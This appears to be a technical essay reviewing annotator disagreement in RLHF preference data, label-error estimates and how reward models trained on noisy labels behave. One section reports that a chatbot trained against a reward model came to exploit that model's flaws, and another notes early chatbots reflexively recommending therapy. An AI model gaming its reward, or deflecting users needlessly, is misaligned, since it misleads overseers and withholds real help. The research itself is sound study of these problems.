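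High agreement under a strict rule shows that people can apply the rule consistently, and that similar annotators with the same training would probably produce similar labels. It doesn't show that the annotators endorse those labels or that the rule captures what most people mean by harm. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers classified television programmes by violence and focused on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A person falling off a trampoline may meet a precise definition of violence, but few viewers would consider it as violent as a gunfight.

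Kraus and Kroll conclude that researchers should let people use their ordinary understanding of vague concepts rather than try to define them exhaustively. That makes sense for measuring public opinion but is riskier for training a reward model, because the model has to score every answer. If the developer's written rules don't determine a score, the annotators' unstated rules will.

HH-RLHF has some of the disadvantages of both approaches, because its labels neither follow a single rule nor show the range of views. A developer could avoid this by training on labels that follow a written rule, and separately asking a larger, more varied group for their own views on a sample of the same items. The developer would then need to change or defend the rule wherever it conflicts with most people's views.

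## Calculating what an agreement figure implies for a reward model

Suppose that one answer in every preference pair really is less harmful, and that each annotator picks the wrong one with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

This rearranges to $2A-1 = (1-2e)^2$, which gives the error rate:

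$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For HH-RLHF's 63% agreement, $2A-1$ is 0.26 and its square root is 0.51, so about 24.5% of labels are wrong. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement implies that about 16% are wrong. Annotators who were wrong 75.5% of the time would also agree on 63% of pairs, so the formula applies only if annotators are right more than half the time. If the two answers appear in random order, $2A-1$ is also kappa, so the calculation can start from either agreement or kappa.

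These results are in line with other estimates. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that estimate 20% to 40% of labels in preference data are wrong or ambiguous. By the formula, those rates correspond to agreement of 68% and 52%, respectively.

### How fragile the estimate is

The formula requires both annotators to be equally accurate, but the 63% compares Anthropic's annotators with its researchers. If annotators are right with probability $q$ and researchers with probability $r$, then

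$$A = qr + (1-q)(1-r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{A+r-1}{2r-1}$$

If the researchers are right 90% of the time, the annotators are right only 66% of the time, so 34% of the labels are wrong instead of 24.5%. If the researchers are right 70% of the time, the annotators are right 82.5% of the time. The published figure isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

The sample is also small, at about 320 comparisons, so a 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from roughly 58% to 68%. Even if every assumption held, the error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

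Pairs also differ in difficulty. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) proposes a model in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. If the coin is fair, two annotators agree on half of the hard pairs, so 63% agreement means 74% of pairs are hard. Half of the labels on those pairs are wrong, which is 37% of all labels.

For any mixture of pairs, the share of wrong labels lies between the results for equal difficulty and coin tossing, as long as there is no pair that most annotators label wrongly.

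| Data | Raw agreement | Wrong labels if all pairs are equally hard | Wrong labels if pairs are either obvious or coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 60.9% | 27% | 39% |
| HH-RLHF | 63% | 24.5% | 37% |
| InstructGPT, training group | 72.6% | 16% | 27% |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3% | 13% | 23% |

Most annotators choose the wrong answer on some pairs, such as those in which one answer contains an invented web link. Shared mistakes raise agreement, so the formula undercounts them. Suppose all annotators make the same mistake on 10% of pairs and err independently on the rest. Agreement of 63% then means 36% of labels are wrong, even if the other pairs are all equally hard.

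### What more labels buy

If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, voting removes many of them. A majority of three is right if at least two annotators are, which has probability

$$(1-e)^3 + 3(1-e)^2e$$

If each annotator is wrong 24.5% of the time, a majority of three is right 85% of the time, a majority of five 90%, and a majority of seven 93%. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, each annotator would be right only 66% of the time, and a majority of three would be right only 74% of the time.

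In the coin-toss model, the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss, so the labels stay 63% correct however many annotators vote.

The benefit of keeping only the pairs on which two annotators agree is similarly uncertain. At 63% agreement, the labels on those pairs are 90% right if all pairs are equally hard, but only 71% right if annotators guess at random on the hard ones. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an example with two annotators, 1,000 items and a kappa of 0.8. The annotators agree on 900 items, but up to 125 of those could be random guesses that happened to match (at 95% confidence). Unanimous items are more reliable in their example with five annotators, even though kappa is lower, at about 0.64. They expect at most 5% of those items to be guesses, because five random guesses rarely all match.

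Averaging labels is more dependable than voting. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten Wikipedia labels had a reliability of 0.89, against 0.45 for one label, and the formula is easy to derive. Part of the variation in labels comes from real differences between items, with variance $S$, and the rest from annotators departing from the typical view of an item, with variance $N$. The reliability of one label is $\alpha = S/(S+N)$. Averaging $k$ independent labels leaves $S$ alone and divides $N$ by $k$, so

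$$\alpha_k = \frac{S}{S+N/k} = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on a dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of the two words in each of 353 pairs. They collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair and compared the rounds. Single ratings had an alpha of 0.574, while the averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940, compared with the 0.946 that the formula predicts.

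Wong and Paritosh argue that researchers who publish averaged labels but report only the reliability of single labels understate how reliable their data is. They recommend reporting both figures, since the lower one describes the labelling process and the higher one describes the labels people will use. This is good advice for toxicity datasets, but it makes no difference to preference datasets with one label per pair.

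The Spearman-Brown formula is for averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. There can't be a single one, because the result depends on how difficulty varies between pairs, as the models above show. Suppose two annotators have a kappa of 0.26, which is 63% agreement. If all pairs are equally hard, the majority votes of two separate groups of three annotators have a kappa of 0.49, close to the 0.51 that Spearman-Brown gives for averages. If the hard pairs are coin tosses, the kappa for majority votes stays at 0.26, but the averages still reach 0.51. This is because an average near one half correctly shows that neither answer is favoured, while a majority vote always selects one of them.

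### What random errors do to the learned rewards

A reward model can average out errors even when each pair has one label, because it learns from many similar pairs. Suppose that a share $p$ of error-free labels would favour answer X, and errors then flip each label with probability $e$. The share favouring X becomes

$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

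Errors move the share towards one half but never past it, as long as $e$ is below one half. The table shows these shares converted to differences in reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, for an error rate of 24.5%.

| Error-free labels favouring X | Reward difference | Actual labels favouring X | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 63% | 0.52 |
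| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.87 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 75% | 1.10 |

Liang and colleagues prove the same result for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They treat the change in probabilities as a weakness of the method. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that the change needn't matter, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly.

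Sun and colleagues are right that only the ranking matters when a system generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward differences matters too, because training also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Halving every reward difference has the same effect as doubling that penalty. A developer could compensate by lowering the penalty, but only roughly, because labeling errors shrink large differences, such as the one between a mildly bad answer and a terrible one, more than small ones.

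Errors also increase the number of labels needed. The share of $n$ labels favouring X varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ when opinion is fairly even. Errors multiply the lead that X has over one half by $1-2e$. To make the smaller lead stand out as clearly from chance variation, the developer needs more labels by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

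The factor is 3.8 at 63% agreement and 2.2 at 72.6%. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor for a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for flipped labels, and they extend the correction to reward models. Their proof assumes that the developer knows the error rate, that errors are equally likely on every pair, and that the starting model's answers are varied enough to learn from.

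The factor of 3.8 is a minimum. If error-free labels for a pair would split 90 to 10, the same error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about 9, because error-free labels would vary so little. If Anthropic's annotators are right only 66% of the time, even evenly split pairs need 9.5 times as many labels.

This calculation can also help a developer decide how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose the developer can afford 30,000 labels, and annotators agree 63% of the time. One label on each of 30,000 pairs is worth about as much as 7,800 error-free labels. Three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, combined by majority vote, are worth about 4,900. So if errors are random and new pairs cost little to produce, OpenAI's decision to have a single contractor label most comparisons was sensible as well as cheap.

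### Disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model expects

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a probability of winning, so even annotators who make no errors will sometimes disagree. The calculation so far has instead counted every disagreement as an error. If 75% of people prefer one answer, two people chosen at random agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%. A dataset of such pairs would have almost the same agreement as HH-RLHF even if every label were correct.

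Sun and colleagues list the assumptions behind this reading of the model. Each answer has a fixed quality, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic. An annotator always makes the same choice for the same pair, so the randomness comes only from which annotator sees it. They point out that the same formula also follows if everyone has the same values but judgements vary from one occasion to the next. Fitting a reward model to the labels can't show which explanation is correct.

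In both versions, people disagree most when the answers are close in quality. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labels favour the better answer if answer quality follows a normal distribution. In one of their cases, 72.5% of labels do, so 27.5% are wrong. Two annotators would agree on about 64% of those pairs, and the simple formula would convert that agreement to an error rate of 24%. Most of the errors left out of the formula's estimate are on near-ties, where choosing the slightly worse answer does little harm.

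A developer can therefore raise agreement by pairing answers that differ more in quality, without finding better annotators. Pairs that are close in quality also make careless annotators hard to identify. On a pair that splits people 55 to 45, two careful annotators agree 50.5% of the time, while a careful annotator and one who answers by coin toss agree 50% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) concludes that when most comparisons are close calls, any monitoring method needs many checked labels to tell careful annotators from careless ones.

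### Two causes of 52% agreement

Suppose a chatbot can either write a cruel joke about a politician or decline. In one population, 60% of people firmly believe it should decline and 40% firmly believe it should write the joke. In another, everyone would decide on reflection that it should decline, but the annotators are rushed and pick the wrong answer 40% of the time. In both populations, raw agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%.

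| | Firm views, split 60 to 40 | Same view, 40% random error |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 52% | 52% |
| One annotator repeats their own answer, having forgotten it | 100% | 52% |
| A majority of 101 annotators says "decline" | 98% | 98% |
| People who, on reflection, object to declining | 40% | None |

With enough labels, both populations produce a stable majority for declining. In the second population, more labels solve the problem, because the majority label matches what everyone would have said with more time. In the first, more labels only measure the 60 to 40 split more precisely, and 40% of people still object to the result.

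No formula based on agreement between annotators can distinguish the two cases, because any given pattern of votes is as likely in one as in the other. Asking the same people again does distinguish them, which is why Abercrombie and colleagues compare how often people agree with their own earlier labels with how often they agree with other people's.

The reward model learns the same reward difference from both datasets, 0.41 in favour of declining. Training the chatbot to earn high rewards then makes it decline in far more than 60% of cases, unless the penalty for drifting is strong enough to prevent this. The minority may therefore hardly ever get its preferred answer, rather than getting it 40% of the time.

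Small panels also make the labels erratic. If three people from the divided population vote, the 40% group wins 35% of the time, so two almost identical requests can get opposite labels depending on who voted.

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can recover both groups' views. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. The groups held opposite views on some items, and annotators also labelled at random up to a quarter of the time. Majority voting and four standard statistical methods recovered the majority group's view well but lost the minority's as the number of divisive items rose. The researchers' own method, which estimates a separate answer for each group and how often each annotator labels at random, recovered most of both groups' views.

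The simulation favors the method because everyone in a group has the same opinion. Real groups are divided, and the people who would object to an answer may have no demographic trait in common. Five labels per item is also few for a minority that makes up a fifth of the annotators, since about a third of the items would have no label from that minority.

The older methods also misjudge annotators' competence, because they estimate it partly from how often each person departs from the consensus. In the simulation, one such method's estimates correlated at 0.58 with annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for the method that allowed for groups. A developer who dismisses annotators based on the older methods' scores could be removing careful people with a minority view.

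### Does human agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Researchers often treat human agreement as the highest accuracy a model could reach. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. The paper's model matched the majority label on 65.7% of test pairs, and the paper attributes most of its errors to ambiguous pairs.

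The rate at which two annotators agree is the lowest possible value for the cap on how often a reward model can match one annotator. Two annotators can disagree because either of them made a mistake, but a perfect model disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator is wrong. If two experts agree on 71.4% of response pairs and all pairs are equally hard, each expert is right 83% of the time, so a perfect model would match one expert on 83% of pairs and the majority of three on 92%. The cap for matching one expert falls to 71.4% only if, on every pair, experts either always choose correctly or choose at random.

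Three labels per pair are too few to locate the cap within the range of 71.4% to 92%, because each pair splits either 3–0 or 2–1 and the agreement rate already determines how many pairs split each way. The model could be between 6 and 26 points below its cap. Five or more labels on a sample of pairs would narrow this range.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled each item yes or no, with probabilities that depended on one feature of the item. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 of these labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, while the kappa between the annotators was only 0.16. The classifier's kappa was higher because it always gave the label it estimated to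 be more likely, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less likely label by chance.

A more realistic version of the simulation included annotators who differed in strictness, annotators who were more consistent, and a model that lacked some of the information the annotators used. The model still beat human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked information, and in seven of them its answers were also partly random. A reward model that can't check whether a recipe for a poison would work may well fall short of experts who can, but that is because it lacks information they have, not because their disagreement limits it.

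Real cases include the Wikipedia classifier that beat three annotators. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels, and a language model agreed with them on 95.7%. If the experts' errors were independent and evenly spread, a perfect model would have agreed with them on about 96%.

Treating agreement as a cap on accuracy can lead researchers to stop too early. *UrbanAlign* (2026) predicts which of two street scenes looks safer to people. Its accuracy was 81.8%, and when the researchers split the annotators into two halves, the halves' majority votes agreed on 81.6% of pairs. The paper suggests that this means the task is solved. But by the same formula as before, each half could be right 90% of the time, which would leave 8 points to gain.

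*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, goes further and treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect. On average, 74.1% of each five-person panel sided with the panel's majority. That is about what we would expect if 69% of people preferred the same answer on each pair. Under that assumption, a model that always chose the more popular answer would match the panel's majority 82% of the time.

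Random errors in the test labels cap the score that researchers can measure, but not how often the model is right. If a model is right with probability $a$ and the test labels with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$M = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If 75.5% of the labels are correct, a perfect model scores 75.5%, and a model that scores 70% is actually right 89% of the time. *TripScore* (2025) applies the same correction to judgements of travel plans with three possible answers, and raises a model's estimated accuracy from 60.3% to 68.9%. When the model's errors are independent of the label errors, a model that is right more than half the time is always at least as accurate as its score.

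Shared errors reverse this. In the dataset where all annotators make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, say by trusting invented links, they agree on 63% of pairs overall. A reward model that always chooses the better answer would match 64% of the labels. A reward model that has also learned to trust invented links would match 74%, although it chooses the better answer on only 90% of pairs. The worse model would score 10 points higher, and collecting more labels from the same annotators would widen the gap.

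Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, found both effects in simulations with five possible labels. When annotators made random mistakes, a neural network trained on their labels was more accurate than its test score indicated. When annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas its test score was too high. Scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55 if the features predicted the true label very well, but could be inflated even above 0.8 if the features predicted it poorly.

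This is also a reason to be cautious when a model beats human agreement. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier that outperforms a realistic simulated human may only have learned the noise in the dataset.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree. This test can't work for preference pairs, because two people who disagree about a pair always make opposite choices. A developer can instead check a few hundred pairs more carefully than the annotators did, for example by opening every link, and see whether the reward model repeats the mistakes in the original labels.

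## How reward models trained on disputed labels behave

Bai and colleagues tested the reward models that Anthropic trained on HH-RLHF, whose labels cover both helpfulness and harm. The models predicted the annotators' choices well but did worse where those choices were a poor guide, such as when a fluent answer was false.

### Calibration to one group of annotators

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its scores match how often annotators make each choice. For example, annotators should prefer an answer 80% of the time when the scores imply an 80% chance that they will. Bai and colleagues grouped new comparisons by the gap between the two scores and counted how often annotators had preferred the higher-scoring answer. Models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harm were slightly underconfident, as annotators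 preferred the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the scores implied.

This calibration is good news for a developer because the model's scores become the reward in the chatbot's training. Despite the low agreement, the labels were enough for the model to learn how often these annotators would choose one answer over another. But a calibrated model also predicts the annotators' mistakes, such as their preference for answers with links that don't work.

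Calibration is also an average over many pairs. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a 75% chance on each of 100 pairs. Every annotator agrees with the model on 50 of them, and annotators split evenly on the other 50. Annotators will side with the model about 75 times out of 100, so the model is well calibrated, even though 75% is wrong for every pair. A calibration test therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes disputed pairs from agreed ones. Bai and colleagues also limit their result to people like their annotators and to scores within the range they tested.

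On the roughly 320 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers labelled, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This is unsurprising, because training on many labels averages out individual mistakes. But the model agreed with the annotators even more often than with the researchers, probably because it had learned some of the annotators' habits, though 320 comparisons are too few to be sure. If everyone's errors were independent, the result would instead mean that the annotators were more accurate than the researchers.

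A separate test used pairs of answers written by people to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for humans. Its three most confident mistakes all involved honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how a U.S. presidential election works, and the model strongly favored a fluent but false explanation over the better answer, which admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The false explanation said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them, when there are actually 538 and a candidate needs 270.

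The test was unusual because Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, while the model had trained only on machine-written answers. The model's mistake still resembles the annotators' preference for answers with broken links, since in both cases the preferred answer looked well researched.

### Less reliable at high scores

Training a chatbot to get high rewards produces answers that score higher than almost anything in the original data. To test whether those scores were reliable, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one model and scored its answers with both. The scores matched at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used in training began to give higher scores than the other. By then the chatbot was exploiting flaws that only the model used in training had. Larger reward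 models were harder to exploit.

This test can't reveal flaws that both models share. The same annotators labelled both halves, so any habit of theirs would affect both models. Asking people is a stricter test. When annotators compared successive versions of the chatbot, its improvement didn't match the reward model's predictions.

As a remedy, Anthropic collected comparisons of the latest chatbot's answers about once a week and retrained the reward model on them. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, annotators clearly preferred a chatbot whose training included these newer comparisons. The test covered only helpfulness, and new labels from the same annotators can't correct those annotators' habits. Good answers are also harder to tell apart. The reward model matched 74% of labels on the earliest comparisons and 67% on the newest.

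The harm comparisons caused a different problem. Each conversation continued from the answer that the annotator had picked as more harmful, so the data contained few good replies to someone who persisted with a harmful request. The reward model learned what a chatbot shouldn't say but little about what it should say instead. Some early chatbots recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed this, and Bai and colleagues advised others to have annotators choose the better answer. The problem would have occurred even if annotators had agreed perfectly about which answer was worse.

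### Training on high or low agreement

If disagreement makes labels less reliable, a developer might train only on pairs that annotators agree about. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this on a general preference, which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. Some pairs had votes from 22 people. All 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man, but they split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip.

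The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering a balanced range of agreement, and a random selection. On 1,267 other pairs, the model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate, and the model trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, along with their averages.

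| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement works better than maximum agreement, but their results only partly support this. The balanced range did best on coherence and relevance but much worse than maximum agreement on factual consistency, and the random selection had the highest average. The test pairs were also selected at random, which favors models trained on a similar mixture.

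The low-agreement pairs failed because a label is almost a coin toss when 22 people split 11 to 11, and a model learns very little from 2,000 such pairs. Unanimous pairs have reliable labels, but they usually contrast a good summary with an obviously bad one, so the model learns less from them about finer distinctions.

The researchers then used the reward models to train a small summarization model and measured how closely its summaries matched human-written ones. Data with a balanced range of annotator agreement again gave the best results, and data with low agreement gave the worst. For a developer whose data has mixed levels of agreement, keeping the mix seems a reasonable default, at least for summaries.

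### Decisive scores on disputed pairs

Even a calibrated reward model might fail to identify disputed pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They studied general preference, although some of the disputes concern safety. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had a strong preference, which was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

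The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs to find the causes. In MultiPref, answer length contributed to 38% of disputes, refusals on safety grounds to 16%, and errors in the answers to 14%. The researchers conclude that most disputes reflect annotators' preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers and didn't have annotators relabel the same pairs, so some of the disagreement could be random.

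Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each dataset. A model that had learned where people disagree should give the two answers in a disputed pair similar scores. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a preference. The average gap was 1.22 points on disputed pairs, and 1.34 on those where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

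Training reward models on every annotator's label, instead of the majority's, made them less confident overall but no better at identifying disputed pairs. On MultiPref, a small gap between a model's scores for the two responses predicted strong disagreement slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 45.8 for majority labels and 43.8 for all labels (guessing would score 50).

A more basic limitation of giving each answer a single score is that two answers can score equally either because everyone is indifferent between them or because half the annotators strongly prefer each. Zhang and colleagues instead train a model to predict two numbers for each answer, a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that represents how much people differ. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$. In training, a difference within 0.5 of zero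 counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference.

Suppose two answers have the same mean reward and their rewards vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If both are 1, it predicts that 28% will call the pair a tie, 14% will strongly prefer the first answer, and 14% will strongly prefer the second. An ordinary reward model would give the two pairs the same scores.

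This method modestly raised the AUC for recognizing disputes, to 61.5 on MultiPref and 58.2 on HelpSteer2, without reducing accuracy at predicting preferences. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each of the five helpfulness ratings, reached 64.8, also a modest improvement, but was slightly less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues used one of the new reward models to search WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbots' answers, but they didn't train a chatbot with any of them. For 21 of the 50 prompts that looked most divisive, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's grader favored compliance in all 21. In a separate test on MultiPref's disputed pairs from Anthropic's harm prompts, a language model chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaced annotators with such a model would get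 consistent labels on disputed refusals, but those labels would strongly favor compliance.

### Contradicting the training labels

Reward models' scores also contradict some of the labels the models were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on HH-RLHF, whose labels again mix harm and helpfulness, and on other data. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. An earlier version, trained without HH-RLHF, had done so in 43%. Training on the dataset changed the scores from contradicting the label to matching it in 26% of pairs, but from matching to contradicting in another 8%.

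Some of these contradictions may be improvements on the labels, although Revel and colleagues' term for them, "alignment resistance", suggests a fault in the model. By the simplest calculation from 63% agreement, even a perfect model would contradict 24.5% of the labels.

The researchers' evidence partly supports this. They had GPT-4 Turbo assess the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference between the two answers in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its judgment matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also matched it, but on only 34% of the pairs where both had contradicted it. Many of the contradicted labels may therefore be mistakes. But language models can share biases, so agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model doesn't prove the labels are wrong.

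Training on HH-RLHF did teach the model to prefer harmless text. Other things being equal, it scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The model was also somewhat sensitive to tone. When another language model reworded a sample of the answers while keeping their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. It was more likely to contradict a label when the preferred answer sounded less positive or the rejected one more positive. Revel and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, labelling features such as tone so that developers can check that the preferred answers don't also tend to be the cheerful ones.

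### Giving annotators more help

Researchers can improve the labels themselves instead of finding better ways to handle bad ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of helping annotators. Their data cover general preference, but some of their benchmarks concern safety.

One experiment began with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks and had the same annotators check new preference pairs under three conditions. The model's average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 when they also saw notes on the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer needed. It rose by 3.2 when they followed a full set of procedures, which included using search engines to check facts and language models to run code.

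Each condition used a different batch of pairs. Before the experiment, models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could have come from the batch alone. The gain of 3.2 is too large for batch differences to explain. It also fits the mistakes in HH-RLHF, such as broken links and false claims about the Electoral College, which annotators will find if they must look things up. Having language models check the labels without human examples added only 0.1 points.

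Liu and colleagues also took pairs from a discarded pool of 14 million, whose labels had failed their checks, reversed the labels, and added the pairs to the training data. The average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and its accuracy at picking the more harmless answers rose from 82.8% to 86.6%. Evidently many of the public labels they had collected were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

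Fact-checking and reversing labels can correct mistaken labels. But if an annotator chose a refusal because they think chatbots should stay out of politics, checking facts won't change that opinion, and reversing the label replaces it with the opposite one. Most benchmarks wouldn't reveal this problem because they count one answer in each pair as correct.

### Adding errors on purpose

In human data, nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so some researchers start with labels they treat as correct and corrupt a known share of them. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, so their results concern general preference. They labeled pairs of answers using a large reward model's scores, which they treated as the truth. They then introduced errors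 into the labels and trained a small language model on the pairs by direct preference optimization. Finally, they counted how often the reward model scored the small model's answers higher than those it had given before this training.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, but fell below 50% when the labels were completely random.

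One would expect this pattern from the number of labels needed to make up for errors. When opinion is evenly divided, that number grows by a factor of 2.8 at an error rate of 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from 24.5%, where the number still rises slowly, to 37%, close to where it rises steeply.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: labels flipped at random, errors that were more common on close pairs, and errors from a reward model with random mistakes in its scores. All three did similar damage at the same error rate. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model didn't help. Removing pairs with similar true scores didn't help with labels flipped at random, but it did help with the other two kinds of error, even when it removed over half the data. Real developers would find this remedy harder to apply,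 because they don't have the true scores.

Other researchers have changed the training loss instead, without singling out harm labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that flipping 40% of labels reduced the accuracy of direct preference optimization from 63.6% to 55.2%. A version that treats every label as slightly uncertain scored about the same, at 55.3%, while a loss that gives less weight to pairs that fit the model badly did better. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compares several such methods on HH-RLHF and another dataset, with up to 40% of labels flipped. One method requires the error rate. The researchers supplied the true rate, but a developer using human labels could only estimate it.

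These experiments don't cover errors that most annotators share, or differences in values. Giving less weight to labels that fit the model badly could make those problems worse. If most annotators trust invented links, the few labels from people who checked the links will fit badly. Labels from a minority with different views on harm will also fit badly.

### Experiments on harm labels

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of these choices on harm labels. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, with about three people per answer. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models on each version, using direct preference optimization rather than a reward model. GPT-4o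 mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new answers.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with identical ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that discarding it makes models less safe. Part of the drop in safety may come from training on less data. About 85% of the answers had some disagreement, so requiring identical ratings would leave around 260 of the 1,761 answers. With three people rating on a five-point scale, many answers would also have no majority rating.

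Comparing the average rating with the first person's rating is fairer, because each provides one label per answer. Averaging produced a reduction in toxicity more than 50% larger than using the first person's rating. This could be because one person's mistake affects an average less, in which case the benefit doesn't depend on people having different values. The experiment measured only toxicity, not whether people with minority views found the resulting answers more acceptable.

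*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found signs in a hate speech dataset that training on majority labels makes a classifier overconfident on posts that annotators dispute. The paper suggests that reward models have the same problem, but only as a hypothesis, since it tested one type of model on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. The results of Zhang and colleagues make the hypothesis more plausible, although most of their pairs were not about harm.

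Some developers now use a language model's safety verdict as the reward instead of human labels. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) checked such verdicts against two human annotators on 200 answers. When the first model is uncertain, the method passes the answer to a second one. A stronger second model helps with these uncertain cases. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while the smaller GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 58%.

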